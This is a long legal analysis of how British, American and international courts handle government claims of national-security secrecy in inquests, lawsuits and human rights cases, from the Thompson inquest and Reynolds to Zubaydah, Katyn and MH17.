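The government's case for trusting ministers is partly that they can consult every agency with an interest in a secret. Boutcher had not consulted the other agencies before he supported the revised gist. An informer in a dangerous foreign country might learn what a coroner had released in Belfast and wonder whether Britain would keep his secrets too. A chief constable in Northern Ireland is not well placed to judge that risk. Ministers, unlike coroners, are also politically accountable for national security.

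The court added that a government department in a civil case can protect a secret by conceding the point at issue and accepting that it may lose, and a prosecutor can do so by dropping the charge. At an inquest, the court said, the state has neither option, because it must give the coroner all the relevant documents and the coroner decides what to release.

These are good reasons to make a coroner consult the minister, but weaker reasons to give the minister's answer so much weight, particularly when the documents may show wrongdoing by the state. In *Legacy Issues*, Deb, Murray and Tan argue that the judgment gives that answer "near conclusive weight" and mainly enables higher courts to correct coroners who do not defer enough. McEvoy and Holder complain that the justices showed little curiosity about whether a minister has a conflict of interest when state agents may have been involved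 in murder. Holder directs the human rights group that represented the Thompson family, and Deb and Murray sit on its board, so neither piece comes from a neutral observer. Their concern is still fair, because human rights law requires investigators to be independent in practice of those whose responsibility is in question.

The government's own evidence supports the critics on this point. An MI5 officer swore a statement explaining why disclosing the revised gist would damage national security, but had not seen the folder that the gist summarised. Sales and Stephens described the reasons as theoretical and general, and the minister's lawyers accepted that the statement should have said more. The court warned that such evidence could become formulaic, but the government still won. If a court must accept any assessment that is rational and supported by some evidence, ministers have little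 incentive to provide better evidence.

Deb and colleagues also ask how a gist could be too vague to help the inquest and still endanger national security. A vague summary could do both if it revealed that the folder concerned an informer but almost nothing about how Thompson died. Their objection is stronger if revealing that an unnamed agent was involved thirty years earlier carries little risk today. Boutcher takes a similar view. In a lecture a week before the judgment, he said MI5 had told him that a promise of permanent secrecy was crucial to its work with agents, but that he did not think anyone could guarantee such secrecy.

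The Supreme Court's use of the deadline is harder to defend. Fee ran out of time because of court challenges to her gists, mostly pursued by the government, and the court then treated the missed deadline as a reason to keep the gists secret. Parliament had set the date, and the justices were right that releasing a gist in an inquest with no verdict could encourage speculation. But when delay counts against disclosure, it benefits the party that wants to keep the records secret.

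### A commission whose disclosures a minister can restrict

The 2023 Act that set the deadline closed 38 inquests into more than 70 deaths, according to McEvoy and Holder. It replaced them with the Independent Commission for Reconciliation and Information Recovery, which reviews deaths and serious injuries from the Troubles. The Northern Ireland Secretary can stop the commission from disclosing information if disclosure would risk prejudicing national security. Four people challenged the Act: two widows, a man who survived a gun attack, and the daughter of a man badly injured in another. The case is named Dillon after one of the widows, Martina Dillon. Loyalist gunmen killed her husband in 1997, and the Act had ended the inquest into his death.

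In 2024 the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland found that the commission could not meet the state's duty to investigate. The court said that the commission's procedures did not involve families enough, and that the minister's power left it without enough independence when deciding what to tell families and the public. The government appealed, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding.

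The court did so largely because the four had challenged the Act before the commission finished any of their cases. They therefore had to show that it would prevent an effective investigation "in all or almost all cases". The UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Application by Martina Dillon, John McEvoy, Brigid Hughes and Lynda McManus* (2026), calls this a high hurdle. A minister might never use the power in a particular review, or might withhold something that made little difference to the outcome. The justices also held that the power has limits and does not give the minister "the final say". They reasoned that an investigation can be effective even if relatives cannot question witnesses, and that nobody can usually tell whether relatives took enough part until the investigation is over.

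This is a reasonable way to decide whether a whole Act is unlawful, because judges would otherwise strike down schemes that might work well in many cases. But it does not show that the commission will investigate any particular case effectively. A family can still challenge the handling of its own case, but probably only after waiting years for the result. If the dispute concerns national security, the court is likely to give the minister's assessment the same weight as in Thompson. The lower courts had declared two other parts of the Act, its scheme of immunity from prosecution and its ban on civil claims, incompatible with human rights. Those declarations remain in force because the government did not appeal against them.

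The government plans to rename and reform the commission. In *Bill to deliver truth for victims and better protections for veterans* (2026), the Northern Ireland Office promises families the fullest possible answers. The House of Lords was due to debate the bill at second reading on 2 December 2026. The bill would let interested parties appeal to a court when the commission withholds sensitive information. Deb and colleagues think this right has little value after Thompson, because the court would review the decision with the same deference.

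### Closed hearings and the Litvinenko inquiry

An investigator could sometimes use secret evidence without making it public. In a closed hearing, a judge considers such evidence without the public or some of the parties present. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can argue for the excluded parties, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. In the Thompson case, the Supreme Court read secret material and heard arguments about it in a closed hearing that excluded Thompson's brother, but Fee could not have held such a hearing to find out how Thompson died.

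Fee could not use a closed procedure because no statute allows one at an inquest. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not create a closed procedure for civil trials on their own authority, since it departs too far from a party's right to see and answer the evidence. Parliament created one for civil courts in the Justice and Security Act 2013. The government had first proposed to include inquests but dropped them from the bill. A successful immunity claim at an inquest therefore removes the evidence altogether, which limits the inquest most when that evidence is central to explaining the death.

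A statutory inquiry can avoid this problem. Section 19 of the Inquiries Act 2005 lets the chairman or a minister restrict who attends hearings and what becomes public. Departments can still claim immunity, but they can usually give the chairman secret documents without fear that the families or the public will read them. The chairman can question witnesses about the documents in private and use the answers in the inquiry's findings.

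Alexander Litvinenko died in London in November 2006 after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium-210. Sir Robert Owen, a judge who acted as coroner, wanted to examine whether the Russian state was responsible. The Foreign Secretary claimed public interest immunity over the relevant documents, and Owen concluded that he could not investigate the question properly without them. In 2013 he asked the government to replace the inquest with a statutory inquiry. The Home Secretary refused, but Litvinenko's widow, Marina, challenged the refusal in court, and the court ruled that the Home Secretary had to reconsider. The government set up the inquiry in 2014 with Owen as chairman.

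Owen held hearings in public and in private. His report of January 2016 named the two men who had poisoned Litvinenko and found that they were probably acting for the FSB, Russia's security service, in an operation that President Putin had probably approved. Owen thought the public evidence alone made a strong circumstantial case against the Russian state, and the secret evidence allowed him to go further. His independence and the detailed public evidence make the findings credible, but Litvinenko's family and other readers cannot check how much the secret evidence added or whether he interpreted it correctly.

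The government also had less to lose in that case than in many others, because the main suspect was a foreign state. Families who suspect British agencies may find it harder to get an inquiry. McEvoy and Holder describe the inquest into the death of Sean Brown, an official of a Gaelic sports club whom loyalists abducted and murdered in 1997. A lawyer for the inquest confirmed that intelligence linked more than 25 people to the murder, including several state agents. The coroner found that he could not continue without the evidence the state was withholding, and asked for a public inquiry.

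The Northern Ireland Secretary refused to hold an inquiry. Brown's widow, Bridie, then aged 87, won a High Court order for one, and a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld it. The appeal judges criticised the advice to the minister because the Ministry of Defence and MI5, whose own covert actions could have been investigated, had made known that they preferred an investigation by the new commission. The government appealed again, to the Supreme Court.

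In Thompson's case, too, the Supreme Court suggested a statutory inquiry with closed hearings as one way to meet any remaining duty to investigate. That is sensible, but a minister must be willing to set one up. The minister also writes the terms of reference, can restrict what becomes public and can withhold parts of the final report if publication would harm the public interest. Disputes over secrecy can continue after an inquiry starts. In August 2026, for example, Farbey (2026) ruled on disclosure in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, a witness's claim against the head of an inquiry that the Defence Secretary had set up.

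### The duty of candour bill

The duty of candour in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, the pending Hillsborough Law, would apply to inquests, statutory inquiries and non-statutory inquiries that ministers set up. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describes two stages. Officials and public bodies would first have to tell an investigation if they have relevant information. Once the investigation directs them to help, they would have to provide that information, point out what is especially important and correct any errors or omissions. Anyone who breaks the duty to impede an investigation could go to prison for up to two years. At the second stage, recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

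The bill was not yet law on 26 November 2026, when UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* still listed it as before the House of Lords. It had passed its second reading there on 1 September.

A dispute over the intelligence services had delayed the bill. In that dispute, campaigners pointed to the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. Pete Weatherby, a lawyer for some of the families, told MPs that MI5 had given the inquiry a false account, according to Hansard's *Schedule 1* (2025), a record of a parliamentary debate. In Hansard's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), a critic of the government's approach argued that the heads of the services should not decide what was relevant, since inquiries could already hear sensitive evidence in private.

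The version of the bill that reached the Lords covers MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the National Crime Agency and police units working on national security. Individual officers would not have to alert an investigation themselves, because the head of their service would do so. If an investigation asked for secret information, an officer would give it to the head, who would normally have to pass it on. This reduces the risk of a leak and makes one senior person responsible for failures, but investigators would depend on that person to reveal that a record exists. An officer who thought the head had missed or hidden something would have no duty under the bill to tell the investigator directly.

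The head could withhold information after applying for public interest immunity, but the investigation would have to see as much of it as it needed to decide the application. The head could also withhold information after asking a minister to convert the investigation into a statutory inquiry, which could hear the evidence in private. The existing rules on conversion would continue to apply to inquests.

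The duty of candour could therefore help a coroner or inquiry discover secret records, but it would not change who decides whether families and the public can see them. The bill preserves public interest immunity, so a coroner in a case like Thompson's would still have to accept the minister's assessment of the harm unless it was irrational or unsupported.

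## How do American courts treat claims of state secrecy?

American courts apply the state secrets privilege, which lets the federal government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. A judge who is satisfied that the danger is real must exclude the evidence, however badly a party needs it. The Supreme Court set this rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), where the withheld record was an accident report. Britain has a similar doctrine, public interest immunity, but its courts weigh the danger against the need for the evidence.

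### The crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment, with nine crew and four civilian observers aboard. An engine caught fire and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians. The civilians' widows sued under the Tort Claims Act, which had made the government liable for negligence in much the same way as a private person. They asked for the Air Force's official accident report and the statements its investigators had taken from the three surviving crew members.

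The Air Force first relied on a regulation that restricted accident reports to its own chain of command. When the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force wrote that releasing the report would not be in the public interest. He formally claimed privilege only at a rehearing, on the ground that the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors, who could reread their statements beforehand but could not discuss anything classified.

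The judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they were privileged. According to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953*, the Air Force refused even that, maintaining that only the government could decide what to withhold. Kirkpatrick then treated negligence as proved and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed the award, with three justices dissenting. Chief Justice Vinson's opinion set out the test that American courts still use. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, but it can claim it even in a suit between private parties, such as one against a contractor. The head of the responsible department must make the claim formally, after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters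 that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim.

Vinson adapted this approach from the rule against self-incrimination. A witness cannot prove that an answer would be incriminating without revealing it, so judges decide from the circumstances. He thought judges could not leave the matter to the "caprice" of officials, but need not read every disputed document. If the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger, a judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private.

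In United States v. Reynolds, the Supreme Court upheld the government's claim of secrecy without any judge having read the accident report. Chief Justice Vinson noted that the country was rearming and that new electronic devices had made air power more effective. The aircraft had been testing such devices, so the report might well refer to them. He doubted the widows' need for the report because they had not accepted an offer to question the survivors, and because nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash.

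That last point also supports the widows' case, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the Air Force could probably have removed the passages about it and released the rest. Vinson did not consider redaction.

### What the report contained

The widows settled for 75% of their original award before Kirkpatrick's court could reconsider the case, according to *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), the appeal judgment in a later suit by their families. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers killed in the Waycross crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records. She ordered those on the crash, which led to the later suit.

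The investigators mentioned "secret electronic gear" but did not describe it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they attributed the crash to errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. They also named the squadron running the project and recorded that the mission needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher.

The families saw the report as an account of negligence with nothing sensitive in it. They argued that Air Force officials had lied under oath and that the widows had settled for too little as a result. The report also casts doubt on Vinson's view that the survivors' evidence would have been an adequate substitute. The three survivors probably did not know everything that the mechanics and the base commander had done wrong, and they might have had to describe their own mistakes.

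The government replied that its claim of privilege had covered the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. The trial judge in the new case accepted this. He also thought that the documents, read in their historical context, could have revealed something about the secret equipment.

Because courts are very reluctant to reopen a final judgment, the families had to prove fraud on the court. Aldisert and two other appeal judges defined this as an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, such as a lawyer, that is directed at the court and deceives it. The families alleged perjury, so they first had to show that the sworn statements had no truthful interpretation.

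The case then depended on the meaning of "its" in the Secretary's objection to any disclosure of the aircraft's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took the word to refer to the secret equipment, while the government took it to refer to the aircraft. The judges found the government's reading more natural, and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. The accident report did contain information about how the bomber worked, so the Secretary's statement could be true, and the judges left the old settlement in place.

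The judges did not decide whether the report contained real secrets, although they said they would have owed the government some deference on that question. They also did not decide whether the Supreme Court had been right to uphold the claim in 1953. Under the interpretation that cleared the Secretary of lying, his claim would cover almost any report on a military air crash, because almost all such reports contain information about the aircraft's performance.

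### When the government prosecutes

The widows had also cited criminal cases, in which the government can withhold evidence that might help the defendant only if it is willing to let the defendant go free. Vinson accepted that rule for prosecutions, because a government that accuses someone must also see that justice is done. He thought the rule did not apply when the government was being sued on terms it had agreed to.

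A criminal trial also led to the best-known defeat for presidential secrecy, United States v. Nixon (1974). A special prosecutor investigating the Watergate cover-up subpoenaed tapes of President Richard Nixon's conversations for the trial of his former aides. Nixon argued that presidents need to be able to speak to their advisers in confidence. The Supreme Court unanimously recognized a privilege for such conversations, but held that a general interest in confidentiality must give way to a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. The trial judge was to listen to the tapes in private and release only what was relevant.

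The Nixon case has limited value to someone seeking military records. Nixon had not claimed that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets, and the justices indicated that such a claim would have deserved much more deference. An investigator who is refused records therefore needs to know which ground the government is relying on, because the need for evidence can outweigh the confidentiality of advice but, under Reynolds, not a genuine military secret.

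### Zubaydah and the Polish investigation

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Husayn, aka Zubaydah* (2022) concerned evidence for a criminal investigation in another country. Pakistani officials working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah in March 2002, when the agency believed he was a senior member of al-Qaeda. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 80 times at one secret site. The CIA then held him from December 2002 to September 2003 at another, whose location it has never disclosed but which many sources place in Poland. He has been at Guantánamo Bay since 2006.

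In 2010 Zubaydah's lawyers asked Polish prosecutors to investigate any Poles involved. The prosecutors requested information from Washington under a legal assistance treaty, but the Justice Department refused on security grounds. The prosecutors closed the case, then reopened it after the European Court of Human Rights found that he had been tortured in Poland. The Justice Department refused a second request, and the prosecutors invited his lawyers to submit evidence themselves.

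The lawyers sought testimony and documents from James Mitchell and John Jessen, the contractors who had designed the CIA's interrogation programme. They used section 1782 of Title 28 of the United States Code, which lets an American court order a person in its district to provide such evidence for use in a foreign proceeding, including a criminal investigation. The government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege.

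Six of the nine justices voted to dismiss the lawyers' application. Justice Breyer, who wrote the main opinion, held that a fact can remain a state secret even after the press and foreign courts have reported it, because confirmation from an insider would remove almost all remaining doubt. The CIA's director had sworn that foreign intelligence services cooperate because they trust the agency never to confirm their involvement. If the CIA broke that trust with one country, others might stop helping. Breyer treated confirmation by the contractors as equivalent to confirmation by the CIA because the contractors had been central to the programme.

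The wording of the lawyers' document requests also mattered, because twelve of the thirteen mentioned Poland and almost any answer would have confirmed or denied that the site was there. Breyer also thought Zubaydah had little need to confirm the location, since his lawyer had told the court that they already knew it and wanted to establish how the CIA had treated him.

Justice Kagan agreed that the location of the detention site was secret but would have let the lawyers ask about Abu Zubaydah's treatment there without mentioning any country. The government had already declassified the subject of his treatment. Mitchell and Jessen had testified about other sites in earlier cases, using code names.

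Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sotomayor, did not accept that the location was still a secret. A former president of Poland had told reporters that the CIA set up the site with his knowledge, and the director did not explain in his statement what further harm official confirmation would do after 20 years. Gorsuch thought the majority had in effect required Zubaydah to disprove the government's claim. He suspected the government really wanted to impede the Polish investigation and avoid embarrassment.

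The majority's argument about official confirmation was reasonable, and resembles the British argument for neither confirming nor denying that someone was an informer, but it does not justify ending the whole case. The government had conceded that Zubaydah's treatment was no longer classified, and a judge could have ordered the lawyers to remove "Poland" from their questions. Breyer left open whether a new application without references to Poland might succeed, but that would mean starting again.

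Under the ruling, foreign investigators cannot use section 1782 to get around a refusal by the American government, even when the evidence is in private hands. The section does not allow courts to compel anyone to give evidence covered by a legal privilege. Investigators can still use it where no state secret is involved. Where one might be, they have a better chance if they ask what happened and avoid questions whose answers would confirm a secret relationship or place.

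### What Fazaga left open

A successful claim of privilege normally removes only the secret evidence, and the case continues without it, but some cases are dismissed entirely. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces one ground for dismissal to an 1876 case over an alleged contract to spy, which held that courts cannot hear a suit whose very subject is a state secret. Judges have also dismissed cases because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The privilege applies well beyond espionage. *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (Lidgett, August 2026) reports that the government used it to defeat a patent and copyright suit over identification software.

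FBI v. Fazaga is about when a court should dismiss a case because of state secrecy. Three Muslim men in southern California sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on people in mosques solely because of their religion. The FBI denied this and said the operation had focused on fewer than 25 people. The attorney general claimed privilege over whom the FBI had investigated, why, and how, and a trial judge dismissed most of the claims.

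The federal appeal court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, revived the dismissed claims. It relied on a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act under which a judge examines secret surveillance material in private to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The appeal judges held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 4 March 2022, the day after it decided Zubaydah.

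That ruling was narrow. Howe explained in *Government can invoke state secrets privilege in lawsuit alleging unlawful surveillance* that the justices left broader questions about the surveillance law undecided. They also did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to dismiss the claims.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the religious discrimination claims on a different ground. It accepted that the government had properly claimed the privilege, but held that a court could not dismiss a claim merely because secret evidence was relevant to the defence. The court could dismiss only if the evidence established a valid defence, and the trial judge could read it in private to check whether it did. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in 2025 by government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, objected that privileged evidence is supposed to be excluded from the case altogether,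 so a judge cannot use it to decide who should win.

Both approaches could be unfair to the people suing. Under the government's approach, they could lose because of a defence that no court had tested. Under the Ninth Circuit's, a judge might rule against them on evidence they could never see or answer. The Ninth Circuit's approach seems less unfair, because a judge independent of the government would at least have checked whether the defence existed.

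The Supreme Court has not chosen between them. Monteilh withdrew his allegations in 2025. The government says he now claims to have organised the lawsuit as revenge for his arrest and imprisonment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). On 6 April 2026 the justices set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider in light of "recent factual developments". Lower courts no longer have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, although the justices' order did not reject it.

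### Should judges read the documents in private?

Those who favour deference argue that judges cannot reliably recognise a secret, because a foreign intelligence service may combine details that each look harmless. Aldisert made this point about the Waycross report, since nobody can be certain what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. Justice Thomas, in a separate opinion in the Zubaydah case, added that a judge's private reading of the documents is itself a risk, since the government can punish its own staff for mishandling secrets but has little control over documents once a court has them. He would have gone further than the majority and rejected Zubaydah's request for lack of need, without examining the government's reasons.

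Gorsuch argued that judges should read the disputed material in private because the government has an interest in the outcome. He cited the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1944 partly on the basis of a military report containing information that officials knew to be false. Claims of privilege have also become more common, rising from 16 between 1961 and 1980 to at least 49 between 2001 and 2021, according to a campaign group's brief that he cited. Former officials' estimates of the share of classified material that does not need to be secret range from 50% to 90%. These figures do not show that any particular claim is false, but they are a good reason not to accept one on an official's word.

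Judges already read secret documents privately in other kinds of case. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered the government to give him a legal memo on its military strikes against boats, so that he could decide whether to release it. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe the order in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The order makes it harder to argue that letting a judge see a sensitive document is too dangerous in principle, but it does not settle what judges should do under the state secrets privilege, because it came in a freedom of information case, where the law favours disclosure.

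The Reynolds case supports having judges read disputed documents privately more strongly than it supports deference to the government. Gorsuch overstated slightly when he wrote that the report contained no state secrets, because the details about the squadron and the aircraft might have had some value in 1948. But Kirkpatrick would have seen at once that most of the report was about Air Force mistakes. He could have asked officials which details worried them and released the rest, or had someone with a security clearance write a summary for the widows. The risk that a judge will miss the importance of a detail is a better reason to consult the government about redactions than to refuse to read the document.

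Letting judges read secret documents in private would not help in every case. The coroner in the Thompson inquest had the secret folders, but the court deferred to the minister and blocked even a summary. American judges who deferred as much to the government could read every document and still block disclosure. If the secret equipment had started the fire over Waycross, Kirkpatrick could have learned why the men died, but the Supreme Court's test would have barred him from telling their widows.

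## What can an international court do when a state refuses to hand over its files?

An international court has no police to seize a state's files, so it depends on the government it is judging to send them. If the government refuses, the court can find that it broke a duty to cooperate, require it to disprove an allegation, or rely on evidence from elsewhere. The court can also draw an adverse inference, concluding that the withheld evidence would have counted against the government. A state that withholds evidence without good reason may therefore lose because of it, whereas in a British inquest or an American lawsuit, a successful secrecy claim removes the evidence, usually to the family's disadvantage.

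### The duty to cooperate

Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to provide "all necessary facilities" for the Strasbourg court to examine a case. A government that cites security must give the judges solid grounds for treating a document as secret. Even then, the government cannot withhold the whole document if it could remove the sensitive passages or supply a summary, as the court explained in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025).

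The European Court of Human Rights applied Article 38 to a classified document in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia [GC]* (2013), a case about the Katyn massacre, in which the Soviet secret police killed more than 21,000 Polish prisoners without trial in 1940. An investigation ran from 1990 to 2004, when the Russian authorities closed it in a decision they classified as top secret. Russian courts repeatedly refused requests from the victims' relatives to see that decision. When the European Court asked for a copy, Russia replied that the document was not crucial to the case and that Russian law prevented it from sharing classified material.

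The judges unanimously found a breach of Article 38. They accepted that states may have real secrets, but objected that no independent body had tested Russia's claim that this decision had to stay secret. The Russian courts had checked only that the right authority had classified it. They had not considered whether releasing it after more than 70 years would endanger national security, or weighed that danger against the relatives' interest in learning how the men died. Russia also had not asked the Strasbourg court for restricted access or a closed hearing. The British courts' review in the Thompson case would probably have satisfied the judges, because those courts read the secret material and weighed the competing interests, even though they deferred to the minister.

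In a separate opinion, some judges of the European Court of Human Rights pointed out that the relatives' Russian lawyers had been able to read the decision, but neither the relatives nor the court's judges had.

The relatives gained little from the finding. By thirteen votes to four, the European Court of Human Rights held that it had no power to judge the investigation itself, because Russia had ratified the Convention only in 1998, 58 years after the killings. The court normally allows a gap of no more than ten years. It can make an exception for the gravest international crimes, but not for crimes older than the Convention, which dates from 1950. The relatives also complained of inhuman treatment, arguing that Russian officials, by claiming to lack evidence of how each man died, had gone back to classing the dead as disappeared. The court rejected that complaint by twelve votes to five.

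Russia therefore lost only for withholding the document, and the court awarded no damages for that because it considered the breach procedural. An adverse inference would not have helped the relatives, because the court had no power to rule on the investigation.

### Evidence from elsewhere

In July 2014 the court ruled on the cases of two men whom the CIA had taken to Poland in December 2002 and held there. One was Abu Zubaydah, whose lawyers later failed to obtain evidence through the American courts. The other was Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi terrorism suspect captured in Dubai in October 2002.

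In *Husayn (Abu Zubaydah) v. Poland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had breached Article 38 by withholding requested documents despite the court's assurances of confidentiality. According to a summary by the court, the government cited confidentiality and a criminal investigation that had been open since March 2008. It also argued that the court's rules were not binding and did not say clearly how the court would protect sensitive papers. The judges replied that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, and that they had an established practice for handling confidential evidence.

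The court did not have Poland's files, but it had a great deal of other evidence. *Case of Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014) lists the reports of two European inquiries, one led by Dick Marty for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly and the other by Claudio Fava for the European Parliament. The judges heard both men and a Polish senator in person. They also had flight data, a letter from the Polish Border Guard and a Red Cross report based on interviews with 14 detainees. Neither inquiry could compel a government to produce evidence, but their work helped the court establish what had happened.

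The court found that Poland had enabled the CIA to detain and torture the two men, had failed to investigate effectively, and had let the CIA move them abroad despite the risk of unfair trials and further torture. It awarded each man €100,000.

Poland's refusal to produce documents seems to have played a small part in these findings. Carpanelli's *Can States Withhold Information About Alleged Human Rights Abuses on National Security Grounds?* (2015) suggests that the judges treated the refusal as a further sign that the Polish investigation lacked public scrutiny, but drew no conclusion from it on the merits. They did consider Poland's failure to cooperate with the earlier international inquiries when they assessed whether it had known what the CIA was doing. The court had so much outside evidence that it had little need to draw conclusions from missing files.

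### The right to the truth

The Polish judgments also address who has a right to the truth about what happened. Law and Pluralism's *Al Nashiri v. Poland*, a summary of the ruling, explains that this right belongs to the victim, the victim's family, other victims of similar abuses and the general public. The Convention does not mention the right, but the court derives it from the duty to investigate torture, just as it derives a duty to investigate deaths from the right to life.

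The right allows some official secrecy, but the authorities must disclose as much to the victim as they can without compromising national security, and must make up for whatever they withhold so that the victim can still argue the case effectively. Carpanelli thinks the court was stricter in practice. It examined the circumstances only briefly before concluding that Poland's sparse and vague disclosures were inadequate, which comes close to a presumption against secrecy in cases of serious abuse. It also treated earlier press reports of supposedly secret information as a possible sign that officials were misusing secrecy. The US Supreme Court later took almost the opposite view of press reports about the same detention site.

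Judges at the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about the right to the truth in 2012, in a case against Macedonia over the CIA detainee Khaled El-Masri. Two thought the right added nothing to the existing duty to investigate, and objected to the idea that it belonged to the public. Four others wanted the court to recognise it more explicitly. The two sceptics were largely right about victims, since an effective investigation must already involve them. A right held by the public could add more, because the state would still owe an explanation after a victim had settled or died. But it is hard to enforce, because only victims and other states can bring a case to the court.

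### Secrecy claimed by the institution under suspicion

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was firmer in *Caso Myrna Mack Chang Vs. Guatemala*, decided in November 2003. Myrna Mack was an anthropologist who had written about people displaced by Guatemala's civil war. Members of the Presidential General Staff, a military body that advised the president, planned and carried out her murder in September 1990.

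Two police investigators soon concluded that the motive was political and named a suspect on the General Staff. The director of the police, an army colonel, suppressed their report and had the courts sent a different one, which suggested robbery and named no suspect. One of the investigators, José Mérida, confirmed the original report in court and was murdered soon afterwards. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the General Staff and the defence ministry also sent prosecutors records altered to suggest that the suspect had not been on active duty.

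A witness described repeatedly asking the ministry for eight documents. The ministry replied at various times that it had burned documents, that it had already supplied them, or that a file did not exist. It withheld others as official secrets. Guatemalan law allowed a judge to read disputed documents in private to decide whether they were really secret, but the ministry would not send them even for this review.

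The court held that state authorities cannot use official secrecy or national security to refuse information to those officially investigating a human rights violation. It also endorsed a narrower principle, that an institution whose members are suspected of a crime can never be the only one to decide whether evidence of it is withheld. This is easier to defend because it allows for genuine secrets as long as somebody independent checks them. Both rules concern what investigators may see, so neither guarantees public access.

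The judges did not have to work out what the missing papers contained, because Guatemala had accepted the facts unconditionally and a national truth commission had already concluded that a member of the General Staff killed Mack on the orders of other officers.

### Drawing conclusions from silence

Ordinarily, whoever accuses a state must prove the allegation, and the European Court of Human Rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the court can shift the burden of proof to the state when only the authorities are likely to know what happened. If someone dies in custody, for example, the court will presume that the state is responsible unless the state can give a plausible explanation.

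Drawing an adverse inference differs from shifting the burden of proof because the court treats the state's silence as evidence of a particular fact. The judges used both methods in the case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia. They first found that Russia controlled the separatist areas of eastern Ukraine, and left it to Russia to show that the separatists had not held a particular place or committed a particular act. Russia had stopped replying to the court in March 2022 and never tried to do so.

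The Netherlands' part of the case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk anti-aircraft missile shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. An international team led by Dutch prosecutors traced the launcher to a Russian brigade. The court agreed with a Dutch criminal court that the launcher's crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Whether the attack was lawful could therefore depend on what the crew had done to identify the target, and only Russia had that information.

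Russia did not dispute Dutch evidence that the launcher, when operating alone, could not tell civilian aircraft from enemy ones, so the crew would have needed another way to check. Russia had refused to tell investigators who the crew were or to let a Dutch judge question the brigade's commander, and it gave the European Court of Human Rights no information about any checks. The court inferred that nobody had checked, which made the attack indiscriminate under the laws of war, and held that Russia had violated the right to life.

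The inference was modest, since the judges used Russia's silence only to fill the last gap in a well-documented account. But silence is ambiguous when a state denies any involvement. Russia could not have described the crew's precautions without admitting that it had supplied the launcher, so it would probably have said nothing even if the crew had taken precautions. The finding against Russia does not rest on the inference alone, because the court found a second violation in Russia's sending the launcher to an area where airliners were still flying and doing nothing to protect them.

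Russia also supplied false evidence. Four days after the crash, its defence ministry presented satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian launchers nearby. Investigators asked for the originals in October 2014, along with the raw radar data. They received some of the radar data in a readable form almost three years later, and never received the original images. They analysed low-resolution copies and found that the pictures dated from different days.

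Russia told the court that it had answered all 29 Dutch requests for legal assistance and had fully carried out 28 of them. The judges looked at the content of the replies and found no real cooperation. They held that Russia had breached its duty to investigate the deaths and a related duty to help the Dutch-led team, as well as Article 38.

An adverse inference can establish a state's responsibility for a death without identifying who caused it. The court said that either a Russian soldier or a separatist must have fired the missile, and it did not need to decide which because Russia was responsible for both. The investigators, who did need to know who fired it, suspended their work on the crew and its commanders in February 2023 because any new evidence would have to come from Russia.

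### Did the states release the files?

None of these judgments forced a government to open its files. The European Court of Human Rights leaves all enforcement of its rulings to the Committee of Ministers, a body of the Council of Europe's member governments (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). The committee can press a government to comply but cannot search its archives. The decision that closed the Katyn investigation was still classified when the court ruled in 2013.

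Russia has since rejected the court's authority. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025), Russia said in its last letter that it would not carry out judgments or pay damages from 16 March 2022. *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* reports that a Kremlin spokesman called the MH17 judgment void. The ruling still gave the families an authoritative account of who was responsible and left any compensation for a later decision.

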